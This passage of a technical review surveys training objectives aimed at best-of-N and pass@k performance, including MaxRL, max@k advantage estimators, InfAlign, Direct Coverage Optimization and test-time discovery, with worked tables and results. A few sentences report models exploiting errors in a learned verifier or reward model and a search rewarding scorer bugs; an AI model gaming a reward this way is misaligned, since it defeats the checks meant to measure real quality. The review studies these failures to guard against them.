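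Thrampoulidis and colleagues applied the same analysis to another proposal by Chen, Qin and colleagues, which mixes pass@k and pass@1 advantages according to the model's success rate p on each prompt. Unless k is small compared with the number of samples, the mixture is almost the same as multiplying the GRPO advantages by 1 − p. The value of k then hardly matters, and the method simply gives more weight to hard prompts. The Chinese company Moonshot also favored hard prompts when training its Kimi 1.5 model, by sampling prompts in proportion to 1 − p.

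The equivalence holds only in the limit of many samples. With 16 answers per prompt, the estimate of p is rough, and two methods with the same F can differ considerably in noise and bias. Still, the result reduces the choice among many algorithms to choosing how much weight to give a prompt at each value of p.

### The link to maximum likelihood

Supervised learning has a standard answer to that question. It maximises the log-probability of the right output, and if any correct answer counts as the right output, that is log p. Its gradient is ∇p/p, so the weight is 1/p. The formula for a geometric series expands this weight into

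1/p = 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …

The k-th term, (1 − p)^(k−1), is 1/k times the weight in the pass@k gradient. Multiplying both sides by ∇p gives the identity at the centre of *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*:

∇ log p = ∇pass@1 + (1/2)∇pass@2 + (1/3)∇pass@3 + …

Maximising the likelihood of a correct answer therefore means optimising every pass@k at once, with less weight on larger k. Ordinary reinforcement learning optimises only the first term, pass@1.

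Adding up infinitely many terms sounds impractical, but the paper's method, MaxRL, needs only a small change to ordinary training. For each prompt, it draws N answers and averages ∇ log π over the right ones, dividing by the number of right answers instead of by N. If none is right, the update is zero. Whenever at least one answer is right, this average has an expected value of ∇p/p, and the chance of that is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The expected update is their product,

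[(1 − (1 − p)^N)/p] × ∇p

which is exactly the sum of the first N terms. In ordinary training, more samples give a less noisy estimate of the same gradient. Here they also change the objective and bring it closer to log p, a match that *RL2ML* (2026) takes as its starting point for a wider family of methods.

The table compares the weights. Only the proportions within a row matter, since the learning rate can rescale the whole row.

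| Method | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pass@1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 10 | 3.3 | 2 | 3.3 |
| Pass@8, exact gradient | 7.5 | 3.8 | 0.06 | 0.0000008 |
| Pass@8, closed-form advantages | 3.5 | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.001 |
| MaxRL, first 16 terms | 15 | 8.1 | 2 | 1.1 |
| log p | 100 | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |

MaxRL and pass@8 both emphasise hard prompts, but MaxRL also keeps learning from easy ones. Oddly, GRPO's weight rises again as p approaches 1.

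Image classification allowed a direct test of the theory, because the exact likelihood is easy to compute there. The researchers trained a classifier on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, with a reward of 1 for the right label. Ordinary reinforcement learning made almost no progress from its low starting accuracy, while MaxRL with enough samples closely followed exact maximum likelihood. On a maze task with a million training mazes, MaxRL with four samples per prompt beat an ordinary policy gradient with 128, at every k tested. In tests of two small Qwen3 language models on four mathematics benchmarks, MaxRL had a higher pass@k than both GRPO and the untrained model in seven of eight cases.

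### The vanishing-signal objection

Yu (2025), in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*, argues that pass@k is useful for diagnosing a model but unsuitable as a training objective. Yu starts from the same gradient. If p is close to zero, the weight is close to its maximum of k, but the samples will probably all be wrong, in which case the estimated gradient is zero. If p is close to 1, the weight is almost zero. And since the gradient on each prompt is only a multiple of the pass@1 gradient, pass@k never provides a new search direction.

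The first point is correct for PKPO, the closed-form advantages and MaxRL, which learn nothing from a prompt when all its samples are wrong. At p = 0.01, this happens 85% of the time with 16 samples. Ordinary RLVR has the same limitation, so this is no reason to prefer pass@1. When a sample does succeed on a hard prompt, pass@k training gives it much more influence relative to the easy prompts than ordinary RLVR does. This matters because hard and easy prompts compete for the same parameters, which *POPE* (2026) calls ray interference. Walder and Karkhanis found that on a set of hard visual puzzles, the model stopped improving under ordinary training but kept improving under pass@k training.

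*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) offers a more direct reply by giving every wrong answer a fixed penalty c, even when all the answers in a group are wrong. Lowering the probability of wrong answers must raise p, the probability of right ones. With G samples per group, the average update from all-wrong groups is c(1 − p)^(G−1) × ∇p, which is c/G times the gradient of pass@G. So all-wrong groups can, on average, improve pass@G, the objective that Yu says has no signal.

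The reply is mathematically sound, but it helps less than it seems to. When p is tiny, so is ∇p, which equals p times the average gradient of the right answers. At p = 0.001, the useful part of the update is about a thousandth of what a single right answer with the same advantage would provide, and the rest is noise from the wrong answers sampled. Penalizing those answers makes them less likely but doesn't show which answers are right. Yu's call for other ways to explore therefore still applies to prompts that the model almost never solves.

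The loss of signal at high p is partly intended. A prompt with p = 0.9 already has a pass@8 of 0.99999999, so a system with eight candidates and a perfect selector gains almost nothing from further training on it. The loss matters if the model must also answer in a single attempt, and both *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* and *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) report that pass@1 can fall under this training. Developers can restore the signal by changing the objective partway through. Walder and Karkhanis trained with k = 8 for 1,500 steps and then switched to k = 1, similar to the two stages used by Chen, Qin and colleagues. MaxRL needs no switch because its weight never drops below 1.

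Yu's point about direction holds for a single prompt, but the weights can change the direction of the total over many prompts. The objection is stronger when a prompt has two different correct solutions. Yu shows that if the model has found one and gives the other a probability below ε, k samples will include the other with probability at most about kε, and training keeps reinforcing the first. Pass@k doesn't prevent this, because it counts the prompt as solved whether or not the samples include the second solution.

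All these methods also assume that the training signal distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, tried the closed-form advantages without known answers, treating the model's majority vote as correct. Pass@k still declined during training. Pass@k training emphasises the prompts on which the model's answers disagree most, and the majority is most likely to be wrong on those same prompts.

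## Training for best-of-N with graded scores and learned verifiers

Many tasks have no single right answer, so candidates are graded on qualities such as a program's speed or a summary's clarity, and the selector tries to find the one with the highest score. The matching training objective is max@k, the expected highest score among k samples. When every score is 0 or 1, max@k is the same as pass@k.

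Max@k rewards a wide spread of scores as well as a high average, because the selector discards low-scoring samples and they have almost no effect. If a generator's scores on one prompt follow a bell curve, the best of eight samples is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. A generator with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 therefore has a max@8 of about 64, while one with a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 5 has a max@8 of about 62. The first generator is better for eight samples, even though it is worse for one.

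This conflict can arise on a single prompt, unlike the one between pass@1 and pass@k. Yu's objection that pass@k never provides a new search direction on a single prompt therefore does not apply to graded scores.

### Credit by rank

A candidate adds to the best score in a set only when it beats all the others, and then only by its margin over the runner-up. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* starts from a formula that expresses this:

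∇max@k = k × average of s(y) × ∇ log π(y|x)

The average is over the generator's own samples. The factor s(y), called the expected improvement, is the average of max(0, r(y) − W), where r(y) is the score of answer y and W is the best score among k − 1 other samples. With right-or-wrong rewards, s(y) is (1 − p)^(k−1) for a right answer and zero for a wrong one, so the gradient reduces to the pass@k gradient.

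The expected improvement is the product of two things: the chance that y beats k − 1 other samples, and its average margin when it does. If P is the share of samples that score lower than y, the chance is P^(k−1). With N in place of k, as is usual for best-of-N, an answer's credit is therefore its average winning margin times the rank weight

N × P^(N−1)

For N = 8 the weights are:

| Share of samples scoring lower | 25% | 50% | 75% | 95% | 99% |
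|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank weight | 0.0005 | 0.06 | 1.07 | 5.6 | 7.5 |

The weights average 1 over all ranks, and only about the top quarter of answers have a weight above 1. An answer at the 95th percentile counts about 90 times as much as the median answer.

*Compute Aligned Training* (Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) multiplies the ordinary training signal directly by the rank weight, using the reward in place of the winning margin. The paper derives this by calculating how fast the probability that best-of-N returns a given answer grows as the generator gives that answer more often and worse ones less often. To reduce computation, it ignores the effect on the other answers' chances of winning. In a test on a protein model with N = 8, this approximation overstated the signal by a factor of 1.26 on average, and the paper recommends a lower learning rate to compensate.

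Noise is harder to deal with. The average squared weight is N²/(2N − 1), which is 4.3 for N = 8 and 32 for N = 64, so the update depends on fewer samples as N grows. Small batches also make the ranks coarse. With four samples per prompt and N = 8, the best sample beats three quarters of the batch and gets a weight of 1.07, no matter how high it scores. To address this, Ousherovitch and Tewari rank each answer against a store of recent scores, with newer ones counting more.

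### An estimator that averages zero

The expected improvement is never negative, so a training method that uses it as the advantage, as Walder and Karkhanis's PKPO does, pushes up the probability of mediocre answers as well as excellent ones. These pushes cancel on average, but they add noise in any one batch.

The usual fix is to subtract the average advantage of the other answers in the batch. For max@k this biases the gradient, because each answer affects the others' advantages. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* removes the bias with a "leave-two-out" baseline. To compute the baseline for one answer, the method recalculates every other answer's expected improvement as if that one answer had never been drawn. The paper proves that the gradient stays unbiased and that the advantages in every batch sum to zero. It also proves that each answer's advantage is the average best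 score of the sets of k that contain the answer, minus the average best score of the sets of k that do not.

Take four answers with scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and k = 2:

| Score | Expected improvement | Best score with it | Best score without it | Zero-mean advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.80 | −0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.80 | −0.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.70 | 0.77 | −0.07 |
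| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.57 | +0.33 |

Only the best answer now gains probability. For right-or-wrong rewards, the same quantity equals the closed-form advantage of Chen, Qin and colleagues up to a scaling factor, so two different derivations lead to the same method.

Training with k = 2 gave a higher pass@256 than PKPO across five mathematics benchmarks, by 2.4% for a 3B Llama model and 5.2% for a 7B Qwen model. The estimated gradient variance on the Llama model ended 77% lower. GRPO remained competitive when the number of samples was very small. However, the language models were trained on right-or-wrong rewards, so these gains are evidence about pass@k. The support for graded scores comes from the proofs and from small simulated problems. The method needs more than k samples per prompt, and its benefit shrinks as k approaches the number of samples.

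### The protein experiments

Ousherovitch and Tewari trained a language model on graded scores. They used ProtGPT2, which generates protein sequences, and rewarded it according to hydrophobicity, a measure of how strongly a protein repels water.

In one task, a hydrophobicity of about 0.35 earned a moderate reward, values around 0.50 brought a heavy penalty, and a narrow region around 0.75 earned the highest reward. A model that improves its average in small steps tends to settle at 0.35, because it would have to pass through the penalized values to reach 0.75. In the other task, the prompt contained a protein and the model had to write one with the opposite hydrophobicity, so an input of 0.3 called for an output of 0.7. The table gives the expected best reward for different numbers of samples.

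| Training | Trap task, 1 sample | Trap task, 64 samples | Opposites task, 1 sample | Opposites task, 4 samples | Opposites task, 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.18 | 11.40 | 7.26 | 8.02 | 8.89 |
| Best-of-2 | 7.97 | 12.16 | 5.36 | 8.84 | 9.96 |
| Best-of-8 | 9.82 | 12.16 | 5.67 | 8.96 | 9.94 |

On the trap task, best-of-N training tripled the reward of a single sample. The ordinary model could reach the high region occasionally, as its score with 64 samples shows, but those rare successes had too little influence on its training. The rank weight in best-of-N training gave such successes most of the influence, and the model trained with it crossed the penalty zone. Pass@k training helped the small model on the cryptography puzzles in a similar way.

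On the opposites task, ordinary training faced no such trap. Best-of-N training made the model's outputs cover a wider range, which lowered the quality of a single sample by more than a fifth. The methods were about equal with two samples, and the best-of-N models were clearly better with four.

Both rewards came from formulas, and Ousherovitch and Tewari designed the first to have a local optimum. The experiments therefore show how the objective behaves on two kinds of reward, but not how often real tasks resemble either one or whether any of the proteins would be useful.

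### Training against a learned verifier

In the protein experiments, the same score was used to select a candidate and to measure its quality. With a learned verifier, the system selects a candidate using the verifier's score r, but the true reward R measures how good that candidate is.

Wrong answers that the verifier scores highly can make best-of-N worse than a single sample. Suppose half of a generator's answers are right, 45% are wrong and score below the right ones, and 5% are wrong and score above them. A single sample is right 50% of the time. Among 32 samples, there is an 81% chance that at least one high-scoring wrong answer appears and is selected, so best-of-32 is right only 19% of the time. If the generator stopped producing that 5%, best-of-32 would be right almost every time, but pass@32 would hardly change because it was already close to 100%.

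Chow and colleagues developed a method that can learn this. The difficulty is that picking the highest-scoring candidate is an all-or-nothing step with no useful gradient. They replace the distribution of best-of-N outputs with a smooth approximation, known as a variational form:

π_bon(y|x) ∝ π(y|x) × exp(λ × Q(x, y))

Q is the share of the generator's own samples that y matches or beats on the verifier's score, and λ grows with N. When no scores are tied, the exact best-of-N distribution multiplies π by the rank weight N × Q^(N−1). For N = 8, λ is about 9, and the approximation gives weights of 0.10 at the median and 5.8 at the 95th percentile, close to the exact weights of 0.06 and 5.6.

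In training, the generator draws N candidates, the verifier picks one, and the true reward grades the pick. If the pick is better than average, the update does two things:

- it raises the probability of the picked answer
- it lowers the probability of answers that the verifier would have scored higher

If the pick is worse than average, both changes reverse. The change in the higher-scoring answers teaches the generator to avoid candidates that would displace a correct answer, and ordinary reinforcement learning has no counterpart to it.

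When the verifier is exact and the reward is right-or-wrong, Chow and colleagues can write the best-of-N distribution without approximation. They derive one method that learns from both right and wrong answers and another that learns only from right ones. The second method's average update equals the pass@N gradient from the previous section.

### Results on Gemma 2B

The main experiments used one Gemma 2B model as the generator and another as the verifier. The verifier had been trained on solutions written by a larger Google model to predict whether a solution was correct.

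Training with the learned verifier as the selector raised accuracy on MATH from 26.8% to 30.8% for best-of-32 and from 22% to 26% for single samples, but barely changed pass@32. Training with the true reward as the selector raised pass@32 from 60.0% to 67.0% but improved best-of-32 much less. Each method did best when evaluated with the selector used in its training. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the verifier's score as the reward performed poorly, probably because the generator learned to exploit errors in the score.

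Pass@32 stayed flat, which fits the idea that the generator learned to avoid misleading the verifier. But best-of-32 beat a single sample by about 4.8 percentage points both before and after training. If the main change were fewer high-scoring wrong answers, that gap should have grown, as it would in the example above. Much of the gain from training may instead have come from better answers overall, since one sample after training was almost as accurate as best-of-32 had been before.

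On code, where tests can act as the selector, the method that learns only from right answers raised pass@16 on HumanEval from 61.6% to 67.1%, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it to 59.8%.

Results depended on the N used in training. The model trained with 32 samples and the learned verifier performed best when tested with any number of samples from 1 to 32. With 16 training samples, the methods aimed at pass@N reached a pass@32 of only 58% to 60% on MATH, about where the untrained model began. The methods for right-or-wrong rewards did better than the approximate method at 16 samples but worse at 32, and Chow and colleagues suspect that the weights these methods use become unstable as N grows.

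These results date from December 2024 and come from a model that is very small by current standards, though a 9B version showed the same pattern. Since then, Tang and colleagues have found larger gains in pass@k with a 70B model, and Ousherovitch and Tewari have replaced the variational approximation with the simpler rank weight. Both used exact or computed scores, so neither tested Chow and colleagues' most distinctive finding, that a generator should train with the same imperfect verifier it will be used with.

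### Changing the reward instead of the algorithm

A learned verifier's score often has no natural scale. Squaring positive scores, for example, doesn't change which candidate wins, but it does change max@k and any training based on it. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by optimising a win rate, which is how often the new model's output scores higher than the original model's when both models go through the same selection procedure.

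They start from the standard method for training on human preferences, which maximises a reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. They prove that, for any selection procedure, some transformed reward makes this method find the best model for that procedure. A developer can therefore keep the algorithm and change only the reward.

The right transformation is hard to find because it depends on the best model, which training has yet to find. It equals the rate at which the win rate rises, measured at that model, as the model gives an output more often. In principle one could alternate between updating the model and updating the reward, but each round would require a sum over every possible output.

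Balashankar and colleagues use a two-step shortcut. They first replace each answer's score with u, the share of the original model's answers to the same prompt that score lower. This calibration spreads scores evenly from 0 to 1 for every prompt and reward model. They then transform u with a function chosen to suit the selection procedure.

The shape of a suitable function follows from measuring the rate at the original model instead of the best one. Up to a constant factor, it is u^(2N−1) for best-of-N. Worst-of-N, where the lowest-scoring of N answers is the one that counts, gives −(1 − u)^(2N−1). That case matters for safety, because an attacker can repeat a harmful request until one of the answers complies. For N = 4, the transformed rewards are:

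| Answer's rank under the original model | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| Worst-of-4 | −0.70 | −0.01 | 0.00 |

The same generator is unlikely to be ideal for both best-of-4, where only the highest of four scores counts, and worst-of-4, where only the lowest does. Under best-of-4, a median answer helps little more than a terrible one, so a model can do better by producing more excellent answers even if it also fails more often. A median answer is almost as good as an excellent one under worst-of-4, so nearly all the improvement comes from removing the worst answers.

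The method improved win rates by 3% to 8% over other training methods in experiments on helpfulness and summarisation with best-of-N, and on harmlessness with worst-of-N. A separate judge decided the wins, which guards against gains that appear only in the training score. Calibration also reduced exploitation of the reward model, even without further transformation.

### Attempts that take account of earlier ones

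Every method described so far draws its candidates independently. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2026) studies what a system could gain if each attempt took account of earlier results.

Suppose a system has two attempts and keeps the better result. A safe option scores 0.5 with probability 90% and otherwise 0. A risky option scores 1 with probability 25% and otherwise 0. The best plan fixed in advance is to try each once, for an expected best score of 0.588. An adaptive plan tries the safe option first. If it succeeds, the system tries the risky option next, because it keeps the 0.5 even if the risky option fails. If the first attempt fails, the system tries the safe option again. This raises the expected best score to 0.608.

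Poiani and colleagues construct cases with a larger gain. In these cases, which involve many attempts, the best adaptive plan scores about 1.24 times as much as the best fixed plan, even though the fixed plan may use a different strategy for each attempt. They also prove that, besides its current situation, a system needs to remember only the best score from earlier attempts and its score so far in the current one. Dropping either score can make the plan worse.

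Finding the exact optimum is NP-hard, so an efficient general algorithm is unlikely to exist, but the paper gives an efficient way to get as close as desired. To learn a plan within ε of the best one, a learner also needs about k times as many samples as in ordinary reinforcement learning, because with k attempts, an event with probability 1/k can decide the result. Distinguishing two success rates near p that differ by Δ takes about p/Δ² samples. With p near 1/k and Δ near ε/k, that comes to k/ε².

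The sample bound is tight when ε is small and the environment's rules stay the same at every step. But the theory assumes a limited number of states and a simulator that the learner can start from any of them. A language model has far too many possible partial answers for that, so the factor of k is a guide to the difficulty but doesn't predict how much training a model will need.

### When only the best find counts

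Scientific discovery is the extreme case of valuing the best candidate over the average one. A researcher who wants a better bound or a faster program needs only one good candidate and can discard the generator afterwards.

*Deep symbolic regression* (2019) introduced a risk-seeking policy gradient for finding a formula that fits a set of data, where only the best formula found matters. The policy gradient learns only from the top fraction ε of samples, and each of these gets credit for the amount by which it exceeds the cutoff. This credit closely resembles the expected improvement, with a fixed percentile in place of the best of k − 1 competitors. The aim is a better best case, even if average and worst-case results get worse.

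Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, apply the idea to a large language model by training it on the very problem they want to solve. They give the example of a program whose record running time is 2,000 microseconds. Getting to 1,900 might take a breakthrough, but if the reward is one divided by the running time, it rises by only about 5%, and ordinary training hardly notices. They therefore maximise an objective that magnifies differences at the top:

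J = (1/β) × log(average of e^(βR))

*Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026), which builds on their method, gives the objective in this form. J approaches the average reward as β approaches zero, and the maximum reward as β grows. Each answer's weight in the update is e^(βR) divided by the average of e^(βR).

No single value of β worked well. Large values made early training unstable, while small ones left almost no signal later, when improvements became tiny. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore adjust β to keep the weights at a fixed divergence of ln 2 from equal weights. Keeping half the samples and ignoring the rest would give the same divergence. By this measure, the method is about as selective as best-of-N with N between 4 and 5, which is surprisingly mild for a method meant to improve only the maximum.

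The rest of the pressure towards the maximum comes from the search. Most attempts start from an earlier solution, which the search chooses based on the best result that solution has led to so far, not the average. The search also favours solutions it has rarely tried to improve. This is a practical version of the adaptive attempts that Poiani and colleagues analyse.

A run consists of 50 training steps with 512 attempts each, and costs about $500 with gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. The results, from January 2026, include:

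| Problem | Best human result | Result after training |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380876 |
| Graphics-chip program on an A100 (microseconds) | 4,531 | 2,198 |
| The same task on an H100 (microseconds) | 1,371 | 1,161 |
| AtCoder Heuristic Contest 39 (higher is better) | 566,997 | 567,062 |
| Removing noise from single-cell data (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.71 |

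The margins range from about one part in ten thousand to a halved running time. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also report significant improvements over ThetaEvolve, a similar system, using the same model and amount of computing. They credit both the objective and the search, but the two systems differ in both, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of one from the other.

These methods depend on a trustworthy score. A search that keeps only its highest-scoring candidate will keep it even if the score comes from a bug in the scorer. Yuksekgonul and colleagues gave zero reward to solutions that failed validity checks, and had experts or the contest organisers review the final solutions.

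## Supervised fine-tuning for many attempts

Supervised fine-tuning usually minimises cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the model's probability of the supplied answer. This loss does not depend on how many candidates the system will draw. When a prompt has only one correct answer, p is also the model's probability of success on a single attempt.

Suppose the system draws 64 candidates. Raising p from 0.01 to 0.018 lowers the cross-entropy loss by 0.59 and raises pass@64 from 47% to 69%. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the loss by the same amount, because it also multiplies p by 1.8, but pass@64 was already almost 100%. Training therefore keeps raising the probability of answers that 64 attempts would find anyway.

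The extra push is harmless on the prompt itself, since pass@k rises with p. Cross-entropy also does little harm in principle. With unlimited data, the loss is lowest when the model gives each answer as often as that answer is right, which was close to the best strategy for eight samples in the earlier example with three answers. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) proves that next-token prediction can teach a model to give likely answers a reasonable probability even when its cross-entropy is very poor. The harm comes from fine-tuning on limited data, usually in several passes, which can make a model more confident than its accuracy on new prompts justifies.

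### Overconfidence on new problems

Chen, Raventós and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 12,000 MATH problems and tested it on 500 others. The model had to give the final answer without any reasoning.

| Passes over the data | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 | pass@4k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
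| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

The model's score on the usual measure rose with every training epoch, but its pass@256 fell steadily. A 70B model showed the same pattern, with pass@256 dropping from 68.8% to 44.2%.

To find out why, Chen and colleagues measured how much probability the model gave to its greedy answer, the one it produces by taking the most likely token at each step. This confidence rose throughout training, yet by the end only a small portion of the highly confident answers were correct. When such an answer was wrong, drawing more samples mostly repeated the same mistake.

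Easy examples did the most harm. The researchers calculated how a training step on unseen problems of each difficulty level would affect pass@256 on the test set. Early in the first pass through the training data, every level raised it. Near the end, the second-easiest level no longer helped, and the easiest lowered it.

Chen and colleagues treat minimising cross-entropy as equivalent to maximising pass@1 on the training set, and attribute the decline to a mismatch between pass@1 in training and pass@k in use. The equivalence isn't exact, because *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* showed that the gradient of log p already contains the gradient of every pass@k. Overfitting therefore describes the problem better than a wrong choice of k does.

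The figures for very large k also need careful interpretation. On the 2024 AIME, pass@4k fell from 80.5% to 35.8%. But AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would score about 98% with 4,000 tries. When a model answers without reasoning, pass@4k partly measures how widely its guesses are spread, and that spread is useful only if the selector can recognise the right answer.

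### Direct Coverage Optimization

The remedy that Chen and colleagues propose, Direct Coverage Optimization (DCO), replaces −log p with the negative logarithm of pass@N:

−log(1 − (1 − p)^N)

Here N is the number of samples assumed in training. The gradient of log pass@N is the pass@N gradient, N(1 − p)^(N−1) × ∇p, divided by pass@N. Since ∇p = p × ∇log p, the DCO gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

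w = Np(1 − p)^(N−1) / (1 − (1 − p)^N)

| | p = 0.001 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N = 1 (cross-entropy) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| N = 4 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| N = 16 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.0002 |
| N = 64 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.008 | effectively 0 |

An example that the model rarely answers correctly keeps almost its full weight, and one that it already answers correctly often enough gets almost none. Chen and colleagues put the cutoff at about p = 1/N, but the weight declines gradually. For N = 64, it is still 0.58 at p = 1/64 and falls below 0.01 only at about p = 0.1. They also replaced any example whose weight was below 0.3 with a new one to keep the batches full, so in practice the method selects data as well as reweighting it.

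Training with N = 256 kept the model's confidence much lower over the same four passes. The best N for a given number of test samples was close to that number. Models trained with a large N did poorly when they had only a few attempts.

The method is harder to apply when a model writes out a solution before answering, because its chance of reaching the right answer is then a sum over every possible solution text, which nobody can compute. Chen and colleagues estimated this chance by sampling 64 solutions per problem, which took roughly ten times as much compute as the training step itself. After five passes, DCO had a higher pass@64 than cross-entropy (64.3% versus 60.9%) but a lower pass@1 (7.8% versus 9.9%). Overconfidence was much milder than with direct answers. Under cross-entropy, pass@64 rose from 51.2% to 61.7% by the third pass and then fell by less than a point.

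### Searching for proofs

In formal proof search, a real system has an exact selector, which it lacks on the tests with direct answers. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5B Qwen model on LeanDojo, a collection of theorems and proofs from Lean's mathematical library. At each step, the model proposes a tactic (an instruction that advances the proof), and Lean either rejects it or returns what remains to be proved.

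Applying DCO to whole proofs helped only a little. On MiniF2F, a set of formalised mathematics problems, the success rate with about 4,000 attempts rose from 37.4% to 38.7%. The researchers then applied the weight to each tactic separately, replacing N with a number they call N_eff. This discourages the model from giving any tactic a probability much above 1/N_eff, so it explores roughly N_eff tactics at each step.

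A proof with m steps then has a probability of about 1/N_eff^m. With N_eff = 8, finding a four-step proof takes about 4,000 attempts. With N_eff = 32, it takes about a million, although a two-step proof takes only about 1,000. A small N_eff therefore suits long proofs made of predictable steps, and a large one suits short proofs that need an unusual step.

| Training | Attempts | Lean library | MiniF2F |
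|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 4k | 55.6% | 37.4% |
| N_eff = 4 | 4k | 56.4% | 39.0% |
| N_eff = 8 | 4k | 56.1% | 39.5% |
| N_eff = 16 | 4k | 56.5% | 37.0% |
| N_eff = 32 | 4k | 55.8% | 37.4% |
| All five models together | 20k | 62.2% | 43.6% |
| Cross-entropy | 20k | 57.0% | 39.5% |

The differences between single models are small, and on a library test of 2,000 theorems, chance alone could produce gaps of a point. The five models together did clearly better than one cross-entropy model with the same total number of attempts, which suggests that they found different proofs. But combining any five separately trained models might have produced some of that gain.

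### Compute Aligned Training

DCO assumes a perfect selector. Ousherovitch and Tewari extend the idea to other selectors in a framework called Compute Aligned Training. They treat the selector as an operator that maps the model's distribution over answers to the whole system's distribution over answers. For pass@N, the operator turns the right answer's probability p into p̃ = 1 − (1 − p)^N and assigns the remaining probability to the outcome "no correct answer found". Training then minimises −log p̃.

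The exact gradient has a term for every answer the model could give, because any of them might affect what the selector picks. Supervised training knows the probability of only one answer, the supplied one. Ousherovitch and Tewari therefore take the same shortcut as in their best-of-N method, the diagonal approximation, which keeps that term and drops the others. What remains is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

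w = (p / p̃) × (∂p̃/∂p)

The approximation is exact for pass@N, because the result doesn't depend on which wrong answers fill the other draws, and w is then the DCO weight. It is inexact for a majority vote, because one common wrong answer is more likely to outvote the correct answer than many rare ones are. A small training step still improves the true objective if the dropped terms add up to less than the term kept.

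They tested the pass@N version on Mistral 7B, an open model, using 5,000 MATH problems for training and 500 for testing. The model again gave answers without reasoning. They trained every version for two passes with cross-entropy loss, then three passes with its own loss.

| Training loss | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@8 | pass@16 | pass@32 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | **15.8%** | 29.6% | 37.9% | 46.3% | 53.7% | 59.8% |
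| N = 4 | 15.2% | **30.5%** | 39.9% | 49.2% | 57.5% | 63.8% |
| N = 16 | 14.5% | 30.1% | **40.3%** | **50.9%** | **59.8%** | 66.2% |
| N = 64 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 38.7% | 49.4% | 59.3% | **67.6%** |

With N = 64, pass@64 rose by 7.8 points and pass@1 fell by 2.3. The standard errors are about two points, so the gain is fairly secure. The loss alone could be due to chance, but pass@1 falls steadily as N rises, as the theory predicts. A developer who doesn't know how many samples the system will draw could choose N = 4, which gave half of the gain in pass@64 and lowered pass@1 by only 0.6 points.

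The weights also predict roughly how many samples one model needs to overtake another. Ousherovitch and Tewari measured how closely the curve of w for the training N matches the curve for the test k, treating all values of p as equally common. By this measure, N = 16 should overtake N = 4 at eight samples, and N = 64 should overtake N = 16 at 32. In the experiment, each pair was almost level at the predicted number of samples.

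### The reinforcement learning runs

Ousherovitch and Tewari also used the weights in reinforcement learning, multiplying GRPO's advantages by w. The model now wrote out its reasoning, and they drew four samples per problem in each run.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 8.27% | 24.09% | 35.80% |
| N = 4 | 8.76% | 25.25% | 36.60% |
| N = 16 | 8.28% | 25.08% | 40.00% |

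The run with N = 4 improved even pass@1, by half a point on 500 test problems. The proposed explanation is that the model found more correct answers during training and so had more to learn from. That is plausible, but the improvement is well within sampling error.

The gain at 32 samples is larger but hard to interpret. In the formula, p is the chance of a correct answer, but these runs used the probability of the entire sampled text. For a worked solution of a hundred tokens or more, that probability is usually far below one in a million, so w is almost the same for easy and hard problems. The weights probably did little to shift training towards hard problems, and something else may have caused the improvement.

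### What the supplied answers leave out

A supervised method can learn from a problem that the model never solves, because the dataset contains the answer, while reinforcement learning gets little or nothing from such a problem. But supervised training does not use the model's own failures. If the supplied answer has a probability of 0.3, the example gets the same weight whether the other 0.7 belongs to one persistent error or to hundreds of rare ones.

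Which wrong answers a model generates doesn't matter with a perfect selector, but it does with a vote or a fallible verifier, because some wrong answers are much more likely to be selected than others. Chow and colleagues' method lowers the probability of answers that the verifier would wrongly select, but it has to sample from the model to find them.

Supervised training also gives no credit for a correct solution that differs from the dataset's. A model may reliably solve a problem in its own way and still give the dataset's solution a tiny probability. The example then gets full weight, and training moves probability away from a method that works.

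Sampling solves part of this problem. The version of DCO for written reasoning estimates how often the model succeeds by any route, and skips problems the model solves more than about 10% of the time. But it still trains only on the supplied solution, not on the samples. Chen and colleagues also tried expert iteration, which adds the model's own successful proofs to its training data but makes no use of the failed ones. One round raised the success rate on the Lean library from 55.6% to 58.6% with cross-entropy, and from 56.5% to 60.1% with N_eff = 16.

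### Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning

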